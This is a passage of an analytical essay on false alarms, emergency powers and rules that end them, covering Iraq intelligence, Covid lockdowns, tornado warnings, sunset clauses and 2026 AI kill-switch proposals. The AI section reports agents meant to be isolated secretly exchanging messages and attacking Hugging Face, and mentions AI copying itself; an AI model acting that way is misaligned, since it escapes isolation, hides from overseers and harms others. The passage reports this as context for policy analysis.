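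Suppose analysts examine 100 real threats and 100 harmless situations. If they warn readily, they might detect 84 of the threats but raise 50 false alarms. If criticism of the false alarms then makes them more reluctant to warn, they might raise only 16, but they would detect only 50 threats. This changes which mistakes they make, but not how well they tell threats from harmless situations. Better methods might let them detect 84 threats with only 16 false alarms, which would satisfy critics of both missed threats and false alarms.

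Criticism over the 2001 attacks may have made analysts readier to accept weak evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. The timing of the error fits this explanation but does not prove it, because analysts were also under other pressures. The agencies had suspected Iraq of hiding weapons throughout the 1990s, partly because they had underestimated its nuclear programme before the Gulf War. Many officials in Bush's government also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein and welcomed evidence against him.

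Reforms aimed at one error can create a different problem. After the September 11 attacks, American agencies shared more data so that analysts could connect scattered clues. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a soldier in Iraq, used a shared network to copy thousands of confidential documents and gave them to WikiLeaks. The CIA had stayed off that network, a decision that critics had faulted but that looked wise after the leak.

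Tetlock and Mellers would rather score agencies on large numbers of forecasts, and have people who disagree settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. One experiment offers some support for judging forecasters by results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability during a ten-month tournament, and found that accountability for outcomes had long-term benefits. But tournament forecasters get results on many questions, whereas an agency blamed for a single disaster learns mainly which mistake angered its critics.

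The Iraq error also affected how other governments treated a later warning. In the months before February 2022, American and British officials told their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. According to a news account quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The road to war* (2022), French and German officials remembered the claims about Iraq and were unconvinced. François Heisbourg, a longtime adviser to French officials, said they considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren't believed about Ukraine* (Bayoumi, 2026) also links the doubts about Ukraine to the Iraq war.

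Iraq was probably only part of the explanation. Some officials also remembered that Washington had recently overestimated how long Afghanistan's government would survive, which was a miss rather than a false alarm. France's most senior general said after the invasion that French analysts had expected the toll of invading to deter Russia. The French and Germans might therefore have doubted the warning even if the Americans had been right about Iraq.

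### Pandemic models and England's lockdowns

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if the government imposed no controls and people did not change their behaviour on their own, a scenario the report called unlikely. It estimated that isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting the elderly would roughly halve deaths. To prevent most of the rest, the government would have to impose much stricter measures and maintain them, perhaps with breaks, until a vaccine arrived.

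The highest figure depended on conditions that never held, so the actual number of deaths does not show that it was wrong. More than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom had died of or with Covid-19 by July 2022, despite three lockdowns and a vaccination campaign, so the warning about the disease was not a false alarm. How much compulsion was needed is less clear, because many people were staying at home before the law required it. Sweden never ordered its whole population to stay at home and had fewer deaths per person than Britain, though many more than its Nordic neighbours in the first year.

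Baroness Hallett, chair of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, described the government's response to the pandemic as often "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). The government advised people to limit their contacts on 16 March 2020 but did not order a lockdown until 23 March. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry cited modelling in which locking down about a week earlier would have led to some 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave. The inquiry also found that misleading assurances from the health department had encouraged a false belief that the country was well prepared.

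*Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. On this view, a government that waits for certainty can end up using greater powers than it would have needed if it had acted sooner.

UnHerd (2025) objects that the inquiry ignored published research on how lockdowns affected mortality and that its conclusion was predetermined. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports a related complaint, that people were treating a model's result as a historical fact. The complaint is fair about the exact number, because the 23,000 is also a projection and depends on how much people would have changed their behaviour without an order. But cases were doubling every few days in mid-March, so a week's delay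 must have allowed many more infections unless voluntary changes had already stopped the growth.

In December 2021 the modellers warned of another wave, caused by the new Omicron variant. England already required masks in many indoor places and advised people to work from home. On 18 December the government's modelling group summarised scenarios in which deaths in England would peak at 600 to 6,000 a day without further restrictions. The cabinet met two days later and decided not to impose any. Deaths peaked in January at fewer than 300 a day.

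Many of the scenarios assumed that Omicron would make people as ill as the previous variant, Delta, but it was considerably milder. Graham Medley, who led the modelling group, said publicly that the group mostly modelled what officials asked for, and that officials would have no decision to make if illness was mild. This approach was reasonable for planning hospital beds, but it gave ministers a set of bad outcomes with no estimate of how likely they were. A minister who treated the range of scenarios as a forecast would have thought a mild wave almost impossible.

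Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland closed nightclubs and restricted gatherings after Christmas. In early January the Office for National Statistics estimated that about 1 in 20 people in Scotland were infected, compared with 1 in 15 in England. The restrictions may have helped a little, but the four nations also differed in when the wave arrived and how cautious people were.

England's ministers had some good reasons for their choice. Early reports from South Africa suggested milder illness, and millions of people had just received booster vaccines. The ministers also had political reasons, since about 100 Conservative members of parliament had voted against the government's existing measures a few days earlier. Their decision was justified at the time if they relied on the evidence, but if they acted mainly out of fear of their own party, they were lucky that Omicron was mild.

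### Whether the public stops listening

Officials often fear that people will ignore the next warning after a false alarm. The best evidence on whether they do comes from tornado warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and researchers can see which ones were followed by a tornado. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), about 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

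Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm rates, using data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They allowed for other influences on casualties, such as a tornado's strength. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between areas, there were 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. The false-alarm rate was about as important as how many minutes of warning people had.

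Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no such pattern in four surveys of a total of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false-alarm rate in people's counties nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took shelter. People did not know their local rate, and generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

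Both findings could be correct. People may misremember what they did or give the answer that sounds responsible, and casualty figures avoid this problem. But places with many false alarms might have more deaths for reasons that Simmons and Sutter could not fully measure, such as less experienced forecasters or fewer basements. It is also hard to explain how the local false-alarm rate could change residents' behaviour so much if they do not know what it is. The effect on deaths is plausible but not settled.

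Forecasters have nevertheless acted on concern about false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they began requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning, although their skill had not improved. As Tetlock and Mellers would expect, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes. Simmons saw merit in the change because he believed fewer false alarms would make people take the remaining warnings more seriously.

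These results are a poor guide to emergency powers. Sheltering from a tornado takes a family a few minutes, so it is worth doing even if three warnings in four are false. A lockdown or a mass vaccination is a much greater burden, and people may be angrier if it proves unnecessary. A television reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that before swine flu the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists fully trusted, and that it had now "lost its innocence". That is one person's impression, but a government rarely has enough large emergencies to measure the effect on trust any better.

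### What went with each response

The table sorts the clearest cases by what happened to the measure or to later warnings. It includes the birth-control campaigns in India and China.

| Response | Cases | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged relaxation** | Recombinant DNA | Frequent new evidence, rules that officials could change one at a time, and researchers who wanted them changed |
| **Abrupt reversal** | Swine flu vaccination, India's sterilisation campaign | A single large campaign, visible harm to the people it reached, and a national election |
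| **Denial** | China's one-child policy | Leaders whom nobody outside the party could remove, and a claim of success that was hard to test |
| **Overcorrection** | Possibly the Iraq weapons estimate and European doubts about Ukraine | Blame for one conspicuous error and few chances to check later judgments |

It is easy to find four patterns in so few cases, particularly famous ones that writers remember because they ended badly or unusually well. Several conditions also occurred together. NIH had both a procedure for revising its rules and scientists pressing it to do so, and no case here shows what either would have achieved alone. Not every case belongs in the table. Y2K needed no reversal because most of the money had been spent by the time people knew the result, and England's decision on Omicron may have been a sensible use of new evidence or an overcorrection that happened to turn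 out well.

The size of the measure probably mattered. NIH could exempt one kind of bacterium, keep restricting others, and reverse the exemption if it proved a mistake. Ford had promised a vaccine for everyone, and officials had no agreed smaller programme to fall back on when the evidence changed. An injection, like a sterilisation, also can't be undone, though the vaccine seriously harmed far fewer people than sterilisation did. This is another reason to prefer measures that a government can apply and remove in parts.

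Outside checks seem to have mattered more than admitting the mistake. The swine flu programme ended within ten weeks because people outside it could see the evidence and had the authority to stop it, even though Sencer and Kilbourne still defended the programme about thirty years later. China's one-child policy had no such outside check.

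## How emergency powers outlast their reasons, and rules that end them

Elections and courts can end a mistaken emergency only if they stay independent while it lasts. Indira Gandhi let voters remove her in 1977, but other leaders have used emergency powers to make their removal impossible.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 percent, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

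Lührmann and Rooney described that earlier version in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured democracy with data from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that collects the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts, and found 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They compared these cases with records of declared emergencies, controlling for economic development, inequality and other influences. When a significant decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy eventually collapsed 86 percent of the time.

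A small risk is still small after a 75 percent increase. If 2 in 100 democracies would otherwise begin to decline in a given year, 3.5 in 100 would do so under a state of emergency.

Another serious weakness of the comparison is that leaders who want to erode democracy are more likely to declare emergencies. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 democracies have such leaders, and 10 percent of these leaders succeed each year whether or not they declare an emergency. Democracy also declines each year in 1 percent of the other 900. If the would-be autocrats declare 30 emergencies and the other leaders declare 100, democracy will decline in 4 of the 130 countries with an emergency and in 15 of the 870 without one. The rate is almost 80 percent higher under an emergency, even though emergencies have no effect in this example. Data on inequality would not correct the error, because they do not show what a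 leader intends. Lührmann and Rooney accept part of this point when they compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but may also make the patient worse.

Individual countries provide better evidence that emergencies can make things worse. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 140,000 people from their jobs and close independent newspapers and broadcasters. In 2017, while the emergency restricted campaigning, voters approved a new constitution that gave him much greater permanent powers. The emergency ended in July 2018, but parliament immediately passed a law that kept some of the emergency powers for another three years.

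The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* covers five countries, including Turkey. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government repeatedly declared emergencies from 2015, over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, and often gained powers unrelated to the crisis. According to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, the Hungarian parliament passed a law in March 2020 that let him rule by decree indefinitely. Parliament repealed the law in June, but made it easier to declare a different kind of emergency for health reasons. In South Korea, by contrast, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but crowds and parliamentary staff helped defeat the attempt overnight, and he lost office.

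The Israeli researchers chose countries where democracy had already declined, so their cases show how an emergency can damage democracy but not how often it does. They note that many democracies have come through emergencies unharmed. The danger seems to depend heavily on who holds the power, and a law passed under a government the legislature trusts may still be in force under the next one.

Emergency powers may give leaders a reason to welcome a crisis. Rooney examined this in *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, using 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments since 1816. A country that expects a war may strengthen its emergency powers first, so a simple comparison would be misleading. He therefore used differences in how detailed constitutions are, which affect emergency powers but presumably do not cause wars. In *Emergency Powers in Democracies and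 International Conflict*, stronger powers were a good predictor of conflict in every test. If this is right, leaders who would gain power from an alarming forecast may have a reason to encourage one.

### Unlawful emergencies

Governments also break the rules their constitutions set for emergencies. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, collected 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13 percent, as unlawful. A government could break the law by declaring an emergency improperly, ignoring the limits on its powers, or continuing past the deadline. Autocracies broke the law more often than democracies, and emergencies declared over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those declared over natural disasters.

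Surprisingly, violations were more common where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve the declaration. One possible reason is that a president who skips the second chamber breaks the law only if the constitution requires its approval. But strict rules cannot be the whole explanation, because among 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found more violations in countries whose constitutions allow emergencies on more grounds.

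The pandemic reversed the difference between democracies and autocracies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions were both associated with a higher risk. Perhaps democratic governments imposed unfamiliar restrictions in a hurry and had courts willing to rule them unlawful, while autocracies already had the powers they wanted. Whatever the reason, citizens with good courts cannot assume that their government will obey emergency law.

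### The ratchet

The best-known account of how emergency powers outlast their reasons is the economist Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that American government expanded in each major crisis of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. He called this a ratchet. Officials and businesses that benefited from emergency programmes lobbied to keep them, courts had accepted new powers, setting precedents that later governments could cite, and people had grown used to a larger state.

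Governments can also use old emergency laws for purposes that lawmakers never considered. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for the First World War, and President Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933 to close the country's banks. Forty years later, a Senate committee found that the emergency he had declared was still legally in force, along with three more recent ones.

Critics question whether the ratchet is a general rule. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that governments often give emergency powers back, and that nobody has adequately explained why these powers should only grow. Federal spending fell from about 43 percent of American output in 1944 to about 11 percent by 1948, only slightly more than before the war. Government also grew enormously in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, so rising incomes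 and demand for pensions and health care may explain much of the growth Higgs attributed to crises. He could answer that spending is a poor measure of power, since conscription and price controls cost the treasury little.

India provides evidence for both sides. In 1978 its new parliament replaced "internal disturbance", the ground for Indira Gandhi's Emergency, with "armed rebellion". It also required a two-thirds vote of parliament to approve a declaration within a month and to renew it every six months. These changes made an emergency harder to declare than it was in 1975. But the constitution still contains the clause that let the national parliament legislate on population control.

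Good evidence supports the modest version of Higgs's thesis, that some powers survive a crisis and governments find new uses for them, but not the claim that every crisis permanently enlarges government. The modest version is enough to justify caution when a legislature grants a power based on a forecast, because even a fairly small chance that the power becomes permanent can raise the action threshold a great deal.

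### Why a world authority would be harder to end

A country can normally leave an international arrangement it no longer wants. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty under a clause that lets members withdraw on three months' notice. A world authority meant to keep a cheap weapon out of everyone's hands could not safely let members leave, because a single country outside it could build the weapon. But if no country may leave, an authority based on a mistaken forecast ends only when its members agree to end it.

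The voting rule would then matter a great deal. Amending the United Nations Charter takes two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. If ending the authority required the same majority, any one of the five could keep it in place for its own benefit. A sunset clause would let any of the five end the authority by refusing to renew it, and a country that wanted the weapon would have a strong reason to refuse. National governments can accept the risk of sunset clauses partly because a lapse in one country can usually be repaired.

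The authority might also control the evidence about whether it was still needed. Lilienthal's consultants wanted their atomic authority to do its own research on explosives. Outsiders would have struggled to show that such research had become safe, because only the authority could legally do it.

An authority founded in a panic would be especially likely to have these faults. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance of AI may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments would then be writing the authority's rules when they were least likely to think about how to end it.

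### Triggers and expiry dates

Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in modern constitutions, which specify in detail how an emergency begins but don't adequately specify how it ends. Rules that end a power work best if the law also limits how it starts, because a vague reason for taking a power can justify keeping it for almost any length of time.

An objective trigger is a finding that people outside the government can check. "A second outbreak in another state" is an objective trigger for vaccination, while "a grave threat to public health" is not. For a distant danger, the trigger can be an earlier event that the forecast implies. If a forecaster expects famine in five years because harvests are failing, the law can require two consecutive harvests below a stated size before the government may ration food.

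Such a trigger fails if the government controls the measurement. The Chinese officials who moved air-quality monitors to clean areas could have avoided any trigger based on them, and other officials could set one off by putting monitors beside a factory. A narrow trigger may also leave out a danger that legislators didn't foresee, which is why they add phrases like "general danger" that cover nearly everything.

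Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that where declaring an emergency was easier, governments declared more of them over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. Leaders facing a revolt seem to declare one even when it is hard to do so. Making emergencies harder to declare may therefore prevent some declarations over natural disasters but restrain governments least during political turmoil, when emergencies are most often unlawful.

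A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless its supporters win a majority to keep it, so opponents no longer need a majority to repeal it. The clause does little if the person who holds the power can renew it alone. Under the U.S. National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency on the Mexican border.

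The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, recommends that Congress make new presidential emergencies expire within about 20 days unless it approves them. Each renewal would need another vote and could last no more than a year.

Legislatures can also renew powers out of habit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times until they lapsed in 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a new version. A vote on a fixed date lets legislators examine a power, but most will not want to be blamed for ending it just before an attack.

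### Larger majorities

Ackerman's rising majorities are meant to prevent routine renewal. He would let the executive act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two months, and further two-month renewals would need 60, 70 and finally 80 percent. In a 100-seat chamber, any 21 members could therefore end an emergency after about six months. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a majority of the National Assembly for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones.

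The government can defeat this rule by keeping opponents from voting. Gandhi's party already held about two-thirds of the lower house when she jailed many of her opponents. The law should therefore require a share of all seats, so that an imprisoned member counts as a vote against renewal. A minority could also block the renewal of a power that the country needs, perhaps to win an unrelated concession. Ackerman accepts this risk because he thinks ordinary laws should deal with lasting dangers. His timetable suits terrorist attacks better than five-year forecasts, because six months may bring no new evidence about such a forecast.

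The legislature's role in emergencies was unclear in the American states of Pennsylvania and Michigan. Before the pandemic, Pennsylvania's governor could renew an emergency every 90 days without limit. The legislature voted in June 2020 to end the Covid-19 emergency, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that the governor could veto that decision. In May 2021 voters amended the constitution to limit an emergency to 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and to let the legislature end one without the governor's agreement.

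Pennsylvania legislators ended the Covid-19 emergency within weeks of the vote. In August they also let an emergency over opioid overdoses lapse, which the governor had been renewing since January 2018. Overdoses were still killing thousands of Pennsylvanians a year, so the reason for the emergency remained. But after more than three years, legislators had had ample time to make laws, and Lazar and Wallace use the time available for lawmaking to distinguish a crisis from an emergency.

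### Court review

A 1976 Michigan law required the legislature to approve any emergency lasting more than 28 days, but a 1945 law let the governor continue one indefinitely. When legislators refused to extend the Covid-19 emergency at the end of April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on the older law. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down that law in October because it gave the governor too much of the legislature's power. Within days, the state health department reissued many of the same restrictions under a public health law. The legislature repealed the 1945 law the following year.

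Five months is quick for a court to rule on emergency powers. In December 2004, Britain's highest court ruled against the detention of foreign terrorism suspects, three years after the detentions began. Abiri and Guidi conclude in *The Pandemic Constitution* that judges around the world reacted "incoherently and ineffectively" to pandemic restrictions because they had few recent precedents. Judges know even less about whether a forecast of a new kind of catastrophe is sound, and they tend to defer to the government's experts.

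Courts are better at deciding whether a government has followed a definite rule than at judging the science behind an emergency. A judge doesn't need to know virology to see that 21 days have passed without a vote, or that nobody made the written finding the law required. Triggers and deadlines make court review more effective, though a government can still respond by using another law, as Michigan's did.

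### Independent forecasters and compensation

The people who stand to gain a power should not also supply the forecast that justifies it. A legislature can separate the two roles by appointing a panel of forecasters for fixed terms and letting the panel choose its own questions. In December 2021 Britain's pandemic modellers mostly answered the questions officials asked, and so gave ministers no estimate of how likely the worst outcomes were.

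Forecasters need to be independent of the industry they assess as well as of government. METR needs the cooperation of the AI companies whose systems it evaluates. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with those companies. Forecasters can also benefit from raising alarm, since a panel set up to study a danger may lose its funding if the danger disappears. Paying the panel for a fixed term whatever it finds would reduce this problem, and publishing its forecasts would let others score their accuracy.

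Governments can still ignore independent forecasters. In 1989, Canada's government allowed far more cod fishing than the country's fisheries scientists recommended. A law can require ministers to explain publicly why they disagree with the forecasters, or forbid them to renew a power once the forecasters' estimate of the risk falls below a stated level.

If a government must compensate the people an emergency measure harms, it has a reason to consider that harm before acting and to end the measure early. Ackerman proposed compensation for people detained in an emergency who turn out to be innocent. The American government took over responsibility for injury claims from the 1976 swine flu vaccinations and eventually paid tens of millions of dollars.

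Taxpayers fund the compensation, so it restrains an official only if the official's budget or reputation suffers. But a minister who fears an enormous bill may hesitate to close a dangerous laboratory. It seems best to use general taxation to compensate people for losses they did nothing to cause, and to publish what each measure cost. No payment is adequate for a permanent injury such as sterilisation, so the law should exclude measures that cause one.

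### The AI proposals of 2026

Several governments and writers proposed emergency powers over AI after a series of security incidents in 2026. In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and 700 of them took part in the attack. These incidents made forecasts of catastrophe harder to dismiss as speculation, although they did not cause one.

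Writing for the Cato Institute in October 2026, Frazier worried that governors might use existing emergency laws against AI before any emergency had occurred. Many of these laws cover any "man-made" disaster and let a governor suspend regulations or take over private property. He cited a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46 percent thought it significantly or moderately likely. He would require objective findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved, so that neither public anxiety nor a company's own warning would be enough to invoke these powers.

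Frazier also proposed that the legislature ratify a declaration within about 14 days. Declarations would last for a fixed period, each renewal would need new evidence and a new vote, and the law would specify which powers apply to AI. He pointed out that Michigan and Pennsylvania changed their rules only after their governors had used the powers, which made the changes "reactive and unnecessarily partisan".

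California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required large AI developers to install a "kill switch" for shutting down their systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked state agencies in September 2026 to work out how to require one. Their report, published on 16 November, recommends letting state officials order an immediate shutdown if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it. The state's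 emergency office would investigate after each order.

The recommendations also include a power to limit the use of AI to design more capable AI, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) presents as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. Unlike a shutdown order, which responds to a particular system that seems dangerous now, a limit on AI research rests on a forecast about where that research will lead, and there may be no clear point at which the danger has passed. The limit is also a form of concentrated oversight, so it needs a sunset clause and regular reviews more than the shutdown power does.

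Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let the technology secretary order specific, proportionate measures against credible cyber threats to national security, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would also let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would receive as much notice as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. They would have to install the necessary equipment and practise using it.

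Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords. The government resisted it on the ground that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A British order could close a data centre in Leeds but could not stop a system running in another country. Kelly (2026) argues in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain would also have to rely less on foreign technology.

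The British government then proposed a clause of its own on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent more of them, with details to follow in regulations. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspection is much milder than a shutdown, but a power that ministers will define later is hard to limit in advance, and the government could use this one without an emergency.

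| Proposal | Trigger | Outside check | How the power ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frazier's reforms** | Objective findings, possibly by an independent technical body | Legislature, within about 14 days | A fixed date, unless legislators renew it on new evidence | A think tank's proposal |
| **California's shutdown power** | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Courts, after the order takes effect | Officials lift the order when the imminent danger has passed | Not binding; needs a new law |
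| **Sobel's amendment in Britain** | A catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | High Court | Operators reopen after reducing the risk and setting up monitoring | Not endorsed by the government |

California's proposal is the closest to becoming law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state legislators can introduce bills from 7 December and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on a shutdown power. Washington has a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, but in November the federal government still had no comparable rules for AI companies.

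A bill based on California's report could borrow from Frazier's reforms. The report leaves officials to decide when the danger has passed, and those who ordered a shutdown may be slow to admit it is no longer needed. A fixed expiry date would force them to produce evidence. The state could also require a finding by one of the licensed auditors the report recommends. It is already considering whether officials, rather than companies, should assign auditors to each system. This would make auditors independent of the companies they test but more dependent on the state that wants to use the power.

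### When a strict trigger comes too late

People who fear a fast catastrophe consider strict triggers dangerous because they delay action. If infections double every three days, waiting two weeks for an independent finding means about 25 times as many cases. A harmful AI system might copy itself to other computers in much less time. Bostrom argues for building surveillance in advance out of the same concern, since the first clear evidence of a threat may be the attack itself.

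Frazier answers that his reforms would not prevent a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis. This is true of legislative approval and expiry dates, which apply later, but less clearly true of an objective trigger, because an independent body needs time to examine a system before it can report.

The law can reduce the problem by requiring stronger evidence for more harmful powers. In the earlier example, a power that did 20 units of harm was justified if the chance of catastrophe was above 4 percent. If a three-day shutdown did only 2 units of harm and was just as effective, the threshold would be 0.4 percent. Officials could reasonably order the shutdown on weak evidence, provided that it ended automatically and extending it required stronger evidence. The law should also prevent them from immediately ordering another shutdown on the same evidence, because they could otherwise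 keep repeating it for years.

California's proposal follows part of this reasoning, since an order takes effect at once and the developer goes to court afterwards. It also recommends that companies report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which may matter just as much. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents communicated for days before anyone noticed, and a legal power to shut them down would have been useless until then.

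Emergency powers that depend on a trigger come too late for some dangers. For example, a shutdown order cannot recall an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded. In such cases, governments have to choose between restrictions that apply before any sign of danger and preparations such as vaccines and secure computers. An emergency law cannot settle whether the danger is likely enough to justify permanent powers, so those who want the restrictions have to show that it is.

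### A five-year forecast with yearly reviews

Suppose a legislature fears that new technology will soon let people without training make a dangerous virus. It appoints a panel of forecasters, who expect the danger to be greatest over the next five years. They think their model of the danger has a 50 percent chance of being correct. If it is correct, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 10 percent a year; otherwise, it is 0.1 percent. The chance of an attack in the first year is therefore about 5 percent.

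The legislature is considering two powers. A broad power would let the health minister stop work at any laboratory without a court order. It would halve the 1,000-unit loss from an attack and do 11 units of harm a year, including the risk that it becomes permanent. A narrow power would only let inspectors enter laboratories and check their purchases. It would avert 30 percent of the loss and do 3 units of harm a year. The narrow power is better than nothing if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 percent, and the broad power is better still above 4 percent. At 5 percent, the legislature grants the broad power for one year.

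A first year without an attack is only weak evidence against the model, since there would be a 90 percent chance of no attack even if the model were correct. The chance that the model is correct falls only from 50 to 47 percent. After four years without an attack, the chance of one in the fifth would still be just over 4 percent. A government that looked only at whether an attack had happened would keep the broad power for the whole period.

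The panel therefore names a better test before the power begins. Each year, independent scientists will ask untrained volunteers to make a harmless virus with the latest technology. The panel thinks most of them have an 80 percent chance of succeeding if its model is correct, and a 20 percent chance if it is not. The legislature writes the consequences into the law:

| Evidence at the review | Chance that the model is correct | Chance of an attack in the coming year | Decision |
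|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack, and most volunteers succeed** | 78 percent | 7.8 percent | Renew the broad power |
| **No attack, and most volunteers fail** | 18 percent | 1.9 percent | Replace it with the narrow power |
| **No attack for two years, and most volunteers fail both times** | 5 percent | 0.6 percent | End both powers |

The test is useful partly because closing laboratories might prevent an attack but would not affect whether volunteers can make a harmless virus.

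The minister might delay the test to keep the power, so the law should end the broad power if there is no result by the first review. The law should also protect the test from the minister's orders, because the early restrictions on recombinant DNA made it harder to study the risks. An actual attempt to release a dangerous virus would be strong evidence for the model, and the legislature could then vote to restore the broad power.

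The figures of 80 and 20 percent are the panel's judgments, and they could be badly wrong. Writing them down beforehand at least prevents the panel from deciding after a failed test that it had expected failure. Two failures in a row might mislead the legislature if the technology improved rapidly in the third year. Since the test restricts nobody, the scientists could continue it after the powers have ended, and a later success would be a reason to consider reinstating the powers.

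The first grant would need a simple majority, renewal for a second year 60 percent, and each later renewal 70 percent. Laboratories that had to stop harmless work would receive compensation, and the panel would include those payments in its estimate of the harm. At the end of the fifth year, every remaining power would expire, even if the last test had gone badly. A government that still feared an attack would have to present a new forecast and persuade the legislature to pass a new law.
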